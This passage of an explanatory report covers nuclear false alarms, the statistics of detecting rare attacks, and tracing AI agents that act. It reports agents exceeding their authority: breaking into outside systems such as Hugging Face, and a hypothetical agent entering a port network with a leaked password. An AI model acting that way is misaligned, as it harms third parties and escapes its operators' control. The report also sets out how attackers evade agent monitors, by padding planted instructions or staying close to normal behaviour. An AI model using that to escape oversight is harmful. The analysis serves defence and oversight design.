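The chip may not fully explain the false alarms. Randomly replacing zeros with 2s can produce counts of 2, 200, 220, 2,000 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

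NORAD could make the most important repairs without knowing the cause. It changed the test message so that it reported only the state of the line and contained no missile count. It added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it, a screen that showed what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm that sounded whenever an attack message went out. The posts also opened a permanent telephone link. In a paper attached to *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), Pentagon officials described this link as a parallel line for overriding false computer warnings. To prevent a repeat of the November false alarm, NORAD moved software testing to a building outside the mountain.

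SAC also changed its rules. Before June, the duty officer could alert the bomber crews at any sign of a missile attack. Afterwards, according to Budura, SAC was to wait until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or the sensors themselves detected something. The change meant fewer false alerts but gave the bombers less of a head start.

Bowsher (1985), the head of Congress's audit office, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that work on the chip, the test procedures and the new facility had cost more than $16 million, and that false events had continued. NORAD's computers and those at the other posts still processed some data differently, so two posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about the differences since 1980 and had removed only about half of them.

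### Petrov, the Norwegian rocket and Hawaii

The Soviet Union had a similar scare shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Its satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no second source, because Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it came over the horizon. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. Petrov later said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system, but he had not been sure. He knew he was right only when nothing had landed 23 minutes later. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

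In 1995 Russian radars worked correctly, but people misread what they showed. On 25 January a large research rocket took off from Norway to study the northern lights, and on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crews never got the message. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

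Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 went out because one employee mistook a drill for a real warning. On 13 January, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded drill message that included the words "this is not a drill", and the employee sent an alert to phones across the state at 8:07 a.m. State officials confirmed with the military within about three minutes that there was no missile, but they did not correct the alert on people's phones until 8:45, largely because nobody had prepared a message for a false alarm.

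In Hawaii, as on 3 June 1980, officials recognized the false alarm within minutes but took about half an hour to end it. Not everyone took the alert seriously. The National Security Archive's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* quotes a remark that most people about town carried on getting their coffee.

### The radar at Opana

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a true one. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent this. The most famous case of an officer dismissing a true warning occurred on 7 December 1941.

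At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at the Opana radar station in Hawaii saw the largest echo they had ever seen, about 130 miles to the north. They phoned the information centre, where almost everyone had gone to breakfast, but did not say that they thought there were more than 50 aircraft. Kermit Tyler, the lieutenant on duty, had little training and no way to check whether the planes were friendly. He knew that American bombers were due from California and told the soldiers not to worry about it. The planes were Japanese, and at 7:55 they attacked Pearl Harbor.

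The navy had a second, independent warning. At 6:45 the destroyer *Ward* had fired on a small submarine near the harbour entrance, and its captain reported this within minutes. Naval officers were still trying to confirm the report when the bombs fell, and nobody had compared it with the army's radar report. Command posts in 1980 had a regular procedure for comparing such reports, which may be the most useful thing the conferences did.

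Tyler was not foolish to accept an innocent explanation that fitted what he had heard, but he looked no further. OpenAI's responders did much the same in June 2026, when they let the hacking test run on. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had a better reason to doubt the warnings, because they had looked for evidence that a real attack would have produced and found none.

### Did the system work?

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the warning system as a whole had worked, because people correctly evaluated the false information from the electronics and prevented any irreversible step. They considered sending crews to the bombers a sensible precaution, since aircraft on the ground would have had only minutes to escape and the crews could not have flown a nuclear mission without many further orders. Brown had reached a similar judgement about the November alarm. In June, though, he told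 Carter that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious.

GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". But GAO wrongly counted the 6 June incident as a fifth threat assessment conference. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that officers kept the incident below that level.

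Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the most substantial case against the senators' view. As the National Security Archive summarises it, Sagan held that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been more hostile. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that the organisation and the design were at fault. Within days of the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had complained that false alerts were "not a rare" event and that people handled them with complacency.

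The conference counts give a rough idea of how much luck was involved. The sensors picked up a possible threat 69 times in the first half of 1980 (182 days). If such detections came at random, the chance of one during the 32 minutes of false displays on 3 June was a little under 1 per cent. A detection then would have removed the officers' strongest reason to disbelieve the displays, at least until they had worked out where the object was going. Such a coincidence would have been more likely in a crisis, when both sides move forces and test weapons more often.

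The senators have the better argument on whether officers recognised the false alarms. The November simulation was coherent and appeared on every screen, but officers saw the flaw in about a minute because the system's designers had given them direct data from the sensors. Low tension may have helped, but Petrov judged correctly when relations were very bad, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner. However, he is a single case, and his assumption that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would have failed against an enemy who began with a small strike.

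Sagan was right about the organisation. On 6 June, NORAD let false warnings from a known fault reach the other posts again, and SAC's crews started their engines in response. The false attack came from the constant test message, which was itself a safety measure meant to prove that the lines worked. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* argues that each added precaution also makes a system more complex. Nobody can measure the margin of safety from alarms that all ended well, because an alarm that ended in nuclear war would have left few people to study it.

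### When there are only seconds

In November 1979, officers needed about a minute to notice that something was wrong and up to eight minutes to settle the matter. In June 1980, they needed 33 minutes to end an alert. An AI agent that acts every five seconds would take 12 actions in one minute, 96 in eight minutes and 396 in 33 minutes. A telephone conference is too slow to stop the agent, but it could still prevent a mistaken retaliation afterwards.

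A program could still make the comparison with the sensors at that speed, because it needs only a fraction of a second. Finding a second sensor is harder. A missile gives off heat and reflects radar waves, and a computer fault at headquarters changes neither. An attack on a network may leave traces only in the records of the machines under attack, which the intruder may be able to alter. Unless a defender keeps a separate record, several alerts may all come from one source, as those on the four screens did in November.

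Judging whether an attack looks plausible would be harder to automate. Officers knew roughly what a Soviet attack should look like, and they noticed when a warning showed missiles landing that nobody had seen in flight. A program can apply such a test only if its designers thought of it beforehand. No one yet knows what an attack by AI agents normally looks like, especially one that nobody planned.

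An enemy could also cause a false alarm on purpose. The officers were confused for some time on 3 June, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that came just after stray data. An agent inside a warning network could supply such data in any quantity.

The senators wanted the people who decide whether the country is under attack to be separate from those who decide how to respond. That advice may transfer to software better than any of the procedures. In the invented flash war, North's software did both jobs. Two programs with different sensors and different owners would be less likely to repeat its mistake, and separating them need not add much delay.

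SAC's first reaction also suggests that people can act before they are certain by taking precautions that are easy to undo, such as starting an engine or disconnecting a server for ten minutes. But the other side can see some of these precautions and may take them for preparations to attack. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert could have raised their own and set off a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

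## How soon can a detector raise an alarm without too many false ones?

As with the missile warnings, real attacks are so rare that even an accurate detection program gives mostly false alarms. A single observation seldom proves much, so the program has to gather more evidence before anyone should believe its alarm. Statisticians have worked out roughly the minimum time this takes.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

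Suppose an attack starts on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 quiet day in 1,000. Over 10 million days, it would catch 99 of 100 attacks but also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be true.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

chance that an alarm is true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

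Here b is the base rate, or how often the event happens, d is the share of real events the detector catches, and f is the share of quiet days on which it gives a false alarm. People who hear that a detector is 99 per cent accurate tend to forget b, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Catching more attacks would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be true. If it also gave a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, half of its alarms would be true. A silent detector is not very informative either, because a broken one that never raised an alarm would still be right on 99.999 per cent of days.

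### Adding a second detector

Suppose people respond only when two equally good detectors raise an alarm on the same day. The table shows what they could expect over 10 million days with 100 attacks.

| Detectors | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two with separate causes of error | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two that share a part | 98 | 1,010 | 9% |

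In the last row, the shared part fails on 1 day in 10,000 and sets off both detectors. A single faulty chip similarly produced false warnings at several American command posts in June 1980. Adding more detectors that rely on the same part would not remove any of those 1,000 false alarms.

Waiting for two detectors to agree also means missing more attacks, because an attacker needs to evade only one of them to prevent a joint alarm. If the second detector caught only half the attacks, 83 per cent of the joint alarms would be true, but half the attacks would set off no joint alarm.

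### False alarms in practice

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied Bayes' rule to a small computer network with a few dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and gave a false alarm on 1 event in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms would be true. If it gave a false alarm on 1 event in 1,000, it would give 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be true. Axelsson also examined test results for existing systems. Several gave 10 to 1,000 times too many false alarms, though the best came close to what he required.

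Axelsson took studies of power stations and paper mills to suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. Security teams now get a larger share of false alarms than that. According to a vendor's figures in The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), only 5.8 per cent of AI-related security alerts were genuine risks.

Anthropic's review in July 2026 found that AI agents had broken into outside systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, a rare real base rate for such agents. A detector that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1 run in 1,000 would have raised 141 false alarms, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would have been true.

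*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured false alarms from detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session and judged whether planted instructions had taken control of the agent. In the eleven earlier evaluations it reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples. The paper calculated that if only 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, one detector that caught 77 per cent of the hijacked sessions would give 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1 per cent of sessions were attacks, only 1 in 250 of its alerts would be true.

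These figures also depend on which harmless sessions a test includes. The same detector wrongly flagged 12 per cent of ordinary sessions, but 39 per cent of a harder set of harmless ones. Another detector, which read the full text of each session, was almost perfect on one set of tests and no better than chance on another. It had learned quirks of the first set, such as the text "2026", which was common in harmless sessions and rare in hijacked ones.

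A more promising approach is to ask a language model whether each action serves the user's goal. Abbasi and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a prompt that Meta had released for the purpose. At a 2 per cent attack rate, 32 per cent of the alerts would be true on one set of tests, but only 5 per cent on the other.

A false-alarm rate can also be misleadingly low when it is measured over small units of activity, such as single calls. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector for signs that an agent is about to leak information. Its threshold was meant to flag 5 per cent of harmless calls, but 59 per cent of episodes contained at least one flagged call. Stopping the agent at every flag would therefore have interrupted more than half of the episodes.

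### Adding up weak evidence

A detector that judges each observation separately must either ignore weak signs of an attack or raise alarms constantly. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds weak signs together. It became a standard tool for detecting when a manufacturing process had begun to go wrong.

Suppose a monitor records once a second whether a server is sending out more data than it receives. This is normally true in 50 per cent of seconds, but while an agent is stealing files it is true in 57 per cent. After each second, the monitor updates a score that starts at zero:

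new score = old score + ln(p₁ ÷ p₀), or zero if the result is negative

Here p₁ is the probability of the observation during an attack, p₀ is its probability in normal conditions, and ln is the natural logarithm. A second in which more data goes out than comes in adds ln(0.57 ÷ 0.50), or 0.131, to the score, and any other second subtracts 0.151. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not make a later attack harder to detect. If more data goes out than comes in during the first, third and fourth seconds but not the second, the score goes to 0.131, 0, 0.131 and 0.262. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a preset threshold.

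In normal conditions the score tends to fall by about 0.01 a second, so it keeps returning to zero. During the theft it rises by about 0.01 a second on average. That average rise is the information per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7.

### The shortest possible delay

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The mathematician Gary Lorden studied this trade-off in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. Lorden (1971) looked for rules that keep the average delay short in the worst case while keeping false alarms a given time apart on average. The best possible delay is roughly:

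delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ I

In this formula, γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the information each observation supplies, in nats. To keep false alarms that rare, a detector has to wait for about ln(γ) nats of evidence. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that no method can achieve a shorter delay as false alarms become very rare, and that CUSUM achieves this limit.

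With one observation a second and one false alarm a year, γ is about 31.5 million and its logarithm is 17.3. At 0.01 nats a second, the alarm would come after 1,727 seconds, or about 29 minutes. The table gives the delay in minutes for other cases. The last column is for a theft in which more data goes out in 60 per cent of seconds, instead of 57.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay at 0.01 nats a second | Delay at 0.02 nats a second |
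|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19 | 9 |
| 1 year | 29 | 14 |
| 10 years | 33 | 16 |
| 274 years | 38 | 19 |

The rule is approximate, and it overstates the delay when each observation provides only weak evidence. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves a more precise formula for attacks that look almost normal. With one false alarm a year, the formula gives a delay of about 19 minutes instead of 29. With one every ten years, it gives about 23 minutes instead of 33.

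### Better evidence or more false alarms?

Doubling the information per observation roughly halves the delay under either formula. Accepting more false alarms is a much less efficient way to shorten it. To get the same improvement, the server's owner would have to go from one false alarm a year to about 240 under the more precise formula, or to about 5,600 under the rough one.

Adding a sensor is one way to get better evidence. If two sensors have separate causes of error and each supplies 0.01 nats a second, together they supply 0.02. If both read the same log, the second may add almost nothing.

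Making false alarms much rarer also adds little delay. If the detector gave one false alarm a year and an attack came once in 274 years, fewer than 1 alarm in 270 would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could give only one false alarm in 274 years, which would add about nine minutes to the delay. But nobody can test a detector for 274 years, so the owner would have to trust the assumptions about normal behaviour.

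The rule gives the delay in observations, so the time to an alarm depends on how fast the agent acts. Suppose a monitor scores every action an agent takes, each action supplies 0.01 nats of evidence, and the limit is one false alarm in 31.5 million actions. The alarm would then come after about 1,700 actions, by the rough rule. That is 2.4 hours for an agent that acts every five seconds and three minutes for one that acts ten times a second. Acting faster makes an agent harder for people to follow, but it does not necessarily help the agent evade an automatic monitor.

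Even so, an agent can do a lot of damage in 1,700 actions, about a tenth of the number in the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent needed only two minutes to copy a database, the monitor on the server would have collected about 1.2 nats of evidence by the time the copy was complete. To raise an alarm in time, with a false alarm rate of one a year, the monitor would need more than ten times as much evidence per second. If no sensor can supply that, the owner can't rely on detection and has to prevent the damage in advance, for example by keeping the database password from the agent or by delaying all large transfers.

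Some signals carry much more information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates that a set of measurements on a language model's output supplies about 3.5 nats of information per token (a word or part of a word) once the model starts making things up. At one false alarm every 100 tokens, or about ten in a 1,000-token document, the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens. Allowing one false alarm in every twenty such documents would raise the minimum to just 2.8 tokens.

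### Delays measured on AI agents

Few researchers have measured how long a detector takes to flag an agent that has gone wrong. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to the records of agents that mostly ran on small models. Dubey introduced most of the faults deliberately, for example by corrupting data or changing the agent's goal. In the example runs, the alarm came one step after the fault began.

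The monitor did less well overall. In one comparison, it caught 54 per cent of failures and gave false alarms on 17 per cent of healthy runs. A simple program that recalculated each agent's stated total from the data the agent had received caught 60 per cent, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The program did better because it used better evidence, but it works only for tasks whose answers a program can recalculate.

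Dubey also tried the monitor on 771 failed runs that other researchers had collected. It caught only about 5 per cent of them at a setting meant to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of healthy runs. Of the failed runs, 61 per cent ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left little time to collect evidence.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a monitor replayed recorded sequences of agent tasks and stopped a sequence once it had collected about 3 nats of evidence. It stopped 31 of the 48 attacked sequences, after an average of 2.68 tasks. The other 17 ended, after four tasks, before it could stop them. The average excludes these 17, just as dwell time excludes intruders whom nobody has found, and including them would raise it to more than three tasks. The monitor gave no false alarms in 48 clean sequences, but with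 so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

### Attackers who behave almost normally

Lorden's rule treats the attack's behaviour as fixed, but an attacker who knows about the monitor can behave more normally. Suppose the agent stealing files sends out more data than it receives in 50.7 per cent of seconds instead of 57. The difference from normal is then a tenth as large, and the information per second is about a hundredth as large. By the more precise formula, the delay at one false alarm a year rises from about 20 minutes to about 20 hours, even if the monitor is tuned to this exact attack. By the time of its alarm, the slower thief would have had about six times as many extra seconds of mostly outgoing data as the faster one had by the time of its own.

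Ramtin and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the limit on false alarms can delay detection even longer by staying close enough to normal. The delay then grows in proportion to the time between false alarms rather than to its logarithm. Making false alarms ten times rarer would make the delay about ten times longer, instead of adding a few minutes.

Some attackers may be able to evade a detector without slowing down. The first detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, and an attacker can control that length. When they added 1,200 characters to the planted instructions, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 77 to 3 per cent. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

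### When normal behaviour changes

A monitor also needs an accurate picture of normal behaviour, and this behaviour can change whenever a company gives its agents a new model or new tools. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one small model and used it on another doing the same tasks, it gave false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model fixed much of the problem. The false-alarm rate of Abbasi and colleagues' first detector rose from 19 to 66 per cent when it recognised none of the agent's tools.

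Many companies have not yet done a first calibration. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reported that many security teams struggle to establish what normal agent activity looks like. Axelsson pointed out that continuously updating this baseline creates another weakness, because an intruder can gradually train the monitor to accept the intrusion as normal.

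The simple version of CUSUM also assumes that observations are independent. But an agent with a wrong password may fail to log in ten times in a row, and a monitor that counted each failure as a separate sign of an attack would raise false alarms too easily. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for language models it may be better to look for changes in how each observation depends on earlier ones. Lorden's bound still holds for many kinds of dependent data, but designers have to model the dependence correctly.

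### No past cases to count

CUSUM does not require a base rate, because its threshold only controls how often false alarms occur. But the person who hears an alarm still needs a base rate to judge whether it is true. Axelsson acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was subjective, and there is even less data on conflicts that nobody ordered.

A record without attacks narrows the range of plausible attack rates only slowly. Ten years without an attack would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,200 a day. At that rate, 45 per cent of the alarms from the first detector above would be true, compared with 1 per cent at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a day. Ten years without an attack would be consistent with both rates.

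Tension between two states may justify raising the estimated chance of attack, but nobody knows by how much. A government that believed a crisis had raised the chance to 1 in 100 a day would calculate from a single alarm that an attack was 91 per cent likely. If the true chance were still 1 in 100,000 a day, 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false.

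## How can overseers tell whose system acted, and on whose orders?

A true alarm shows that an attack is under way, but seldom who is behind it. In the earlier example, investigators needed three weeks to trace the attack on the port to a foreign contractor. Even then, port officials did not know whether anyone at the contractor, or in its government, had wanted the attack.

### Four questions

Investigators must answer four questions to attribute an AI agent's act, and different people hold the evidence for each. The table applies these questions to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

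| Question | Who holds the evidence | Answer for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine sent the commands? | The victim, internet and cloud companies | Machines that included OpenAI's package server |
| Which model was it, and which instance? | The model company or the operator | OpenAI models under test, about 700 agents |
| Who operated it? | The model company or the cloud company | OpenAI |
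| Did a person order it, allow it or not know of it? | The operator's staff and records | Nobody ordered it |

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, tools and history. Thousands of customers may be running instances of the same model at once, so identifying the model does little to identify the operator.

Knowing who ordered an attack, if anyone did, lets overseers tell a deliberate attack from an unsanctioned conflict. If a minister ordered the break-in at the port, more attacks may follow, and the port's government has a reason to deter them. If nobody ordered it, a phone call might end the matter, and retaliation could start a war that neither side wanted. The port's own records would look the same in both cases.

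The hardest cases are those in which somebody allowed the act. Suppose an official learns on Monday that an agent has strayed into a rival's network, and leaves it there until Friday because the files are useful. The intrusion is now deliberate, although the agent's behaviour has not changed. States can also hide their part in an attack by delegating the work to outsiders, as *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes.

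A state may be liable for an attack even if nobody ordered it. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its officials' acts even when the officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If the same rule covers a ministry's AI agents, the state would owe reparation for an attack it never wanted. The victim still needs to know whether anyone ordered the attack in order to judge what will happen next.

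### How investigators attribute cyberattacks

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, technicians establish how the intruder got in and what it did. At the operational level, analysts combine these findings with other intelligence to work out what kind of operation it was and what skills and preparation it needed. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because a program's code rarely reveals a motive. For example, a brief power cut after an intrusion could be a warning, a failed attempt at something worse, or an accident caused by a spy who was only looking around.

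Many of the tactical clues come from human habits. American prosecutors noted that a group of Chinese military hackers switched off their control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. In another case, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration records to link a hacker's nickname to a real name, then used photographs in an online album to link the hacker to a military headquarters in Shanghai. Attackers also reuse servers and code from one operation to the next.

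An AI agent provides fewer clues of this kind. It doesn't take breaks or have personal photos, and it can write new code for each target. Its style may reveal which model it uses, but many operators use the same model. But an agent that nobody told to attack may have no reason to hide from the victim. The first two or three questions could then be easier to answer than when the attacker is a professional spy, though it would be harder to establish who gave the order.

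States have an advantage at the higher levels because they can draw on evidence from beyond the victim's computers. American investigators used intercepted communications, human sources and even old aerial images of suspected buildings to study Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Although an intercepted order is strong evidence that somebody gave one, investigators who intercept none have much weaker evidence that none was given.

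Rid and Buchanan conclude that attackers cannot count on staying anonymous, since one mistake may expose them. They also warn that attribution gets worse when investigators have less time, and that political events can move faster than the investigation.

### NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer

NotPetya was a destructive program that looked like ransomware but gave victims no workable way to recover their files. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software and spread around the world. PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents* (2018) dates the first reports to 27 June 2017. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain blamed Russia too on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and the United States followed the same day.

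In the British statement quoted by The Washington Times (2018), the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The government then used this "high confidence assessment and the broader context" to judge that the Kremlin was responsible too. DW reported that the White House called the attack part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine.

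Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya and pointed out that it had hit Russian companies too. Those victims are weak evidence of innocence, because a self-spreading program can easily go further than its makers intended. But they show how hard it is to infer from the damage what was ordered.

Olympic Destroyer was harder to attribute because its makers had planted false clues. The program disrupted Wi-Fi, the ticketing website and other systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018. Within days, researchers found traces that pointed to North Korea, China and Russia. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program showing which tool versions built it. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from North Korean malware, which looked like proof of a North Korean origin.

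A month later, the security firm Kaspersky showed that the attackers had forged the record by copying it from elsewhere and pasting it into the program. The record listed tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only much newer tools could have produced. Kaspersky could expose the forgery because the code was a separate source of evidence that the attackers had not falsified.

| Stage | NotPetya | Olympic Destroyer |
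|---|---|---|
| Attack | 27 June 2017 | 9 February 2018 |
| First officials blame Russia | 4 days (Ukraine's security service) | 15 days (unnamed US officials, in the press) |
| Britain formally blames Russia | 233 days | 983 days |
| US charges against six Russian military intelligence officers | 1,210 days | 983 days |

These figures measure when governments spoke publicly, but the governments may have known much earlier. *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had reached its conclusion about NotPetya by November 2017. Even so, a government in a crisis would have only hours or days to identify the attacker, and the early evidence on Olympic Destroyer would have misled it.

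An agent can also leave false clues without meaning to. If it logs in with a stolen password and sends its traffic through a machine it has taken over, the victim's records will point to two innocent parties.

### Making agents traceable

Several researchers want agents to carry proof of who runs them, which would give investigators a place to start. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three connected measures. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance. Identity binding links that instance, or its actions, to a person or company who can answer for it. Certification adds claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval. An earlier paper by Chan and other co-authors, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), argued that such identifiers should be combined with activity logs and real-time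 monitoring.

Existing identifiers provide only part of this information. An internet address may change or serve several customers, and a login token usually works for a single service. If an agent splits its task among sub-agents, an ID could link their acts to the agent that created them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for an ID for each instance, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. It adds that organisations should decide in advance who is accountable for what, because there may be no single decisive actor to find afterwards.

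An ID shows who runs an agent but not what anyone asked it to do. Signed delegation is meant to show that too. The signer of a digital message keeps one key secret and publishes a matching key, which anyone can use to check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it. A user could sign a statement that names the agent, the task and an expiry time. If the agent passed on part of the task, it would sign a narrower statement for the sub-agent. A server could then follow the chain of signatures back to the user.

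NIST, the US standards agency, is considering how to identify AI agents and trace their actions to the people who authorised them, using standards that companies already use. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list several candidates in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, including OAuth, which lets a program act in a user's account without having the user's password. They also asked the public how to handle delegation and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later disown them. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

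NIST's project will at first cover agents inside a company's own systems. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a port authority under attack would need to identify.

Signatures also require a registry, because a published key is of little use to the port unless someone has recorded whose key it is and whom to call at night. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to number plates, which connect a car to its driver through a registry. They leave open whether agents need a registry of their own.

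### One request, from a person to a server

The contractor's agent at the port can illustrate how much these proposals would help.

1. At 18:00 an employee tells the agent to collect shipping schedules by morning. The contractor's software records the instruction.
2. The agent sends the instruction to the company that hosts its model, and the model returns a command to run. The model company stores the exchange under the contractor's account.
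3. The agent runs its commands on a rented cloud computer. The cloud company knows who pays for the machine but does not know what it is doing.
4. At 01:50 the agent asks the port's public server for the schedules. The server refuses.
5. At 02:00 the agent logs in to the port's internal network with a clerk's leaked password.

Today, the port would learn only the time of the login, the cloud computer's address and the name of a clerk who was asleep. The cloud company could identify the contractor, but might do so only after a legal request from abroad. The model company has the most revealing records, but does not know that the port exists.

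Suppose the request at 01:50 had to carry an ID and a signed delegation. The port's server would then have the contractor's name, a contact, the agent's number and a statement that the agent may read public schedules until 06:00. The login at 02:00 would carry none of this, because the agent was posing as the clerk. But both came from the same address, ten minutes apart, so the port could connect them and phone the contractor that morning instead of three weeks later.

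The signed statement would also show that the agent did much more than the contractor had authorised. This is some evidence that nobody ordered the break-in, but a contractor that wanted one could have signed the same harmless statement and given the real instruction elsewhere. Signatures therefore can't prove that no order was given, although a signed order to attack would nearly prove that one was.

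### Searching the model company's records

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which does not require agents to carry an ID. The victim can see what the agent does and the model company can see the account, but neither can connect the two. Investigators would therefore plant a distinctive item, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The agent then passes the item to its model as part of its next request. Investigators would ask model companies to search their records for the few minutes when the agent was likely to have read it, and the company that finds the item can identify the account.

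In the researchers' tests, an exact search found every such code unless the agent's own software had removed it on the way. An operator who wants to hide can remove or reword anything that looks like a code, so the researchers also planted combinations of ordinary features, such as a web page's purpose, layout and style, which an agent cannot easily ignore while doing its job. When they planted five features and counted any four as a match, the search identified 96.4 per cent of marked hacking sessions and wrongly matched 3.6 per cent of unmarked ones. If a model company had 10,000 sessions running at the time, about 360 innocent ones would match, so the company would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

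When an operator who knew the list of possible features rewrote them, the search found only 71 per cent of the marked hacking sessions. In related tests, this kind of rewriting also made the agent much worse at hacking.

The method could have helped Hugging Face, which learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI compared credentials with it. It would help much less between hostile states. It does not cover models that operators run on their own computers, and it assumes the model company answers honestly. It also requires whoever runs the model to keep searchable records and share the result, and a government laboratory might do neither. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, and investigators would still have to find out what its owner intended.

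### What critics object to

Hostile actors such as spy agencies have no reason to label their agents with IDs. But IDs could still help trace unsanctioned attacks, which often come from operators who meant no harm and would have followed the rules, like the contractor. Labels would also narrow the search, because investigators could set aside most legitimate traffic, and servers could refuse unlabelled agents. However, once most agents carry IDs, a government may assume that an agent without one is hostile when somebody has merely configured it badly.

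Attackers can also steal IDs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used leaked access tokens, and similar agents could presumably steal another agent's credentials. A stolen ID is worse than none, because it points to an innocent operator. Short expiry times and quick cancellation limit the damage, but they do not help if the attacker takes over the body that issues the credentials. Rid and Buchanan describe how a hacker who claimed to be Iranian broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates for Google and others. This let him intercept the encrypted email of as many as 300,000 Iranians.

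Certificates can mislead even when nobody steals them. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. The company often didn't do the checks it claimed to do, and sites with its seal were less trustworthy on average than sites without it.

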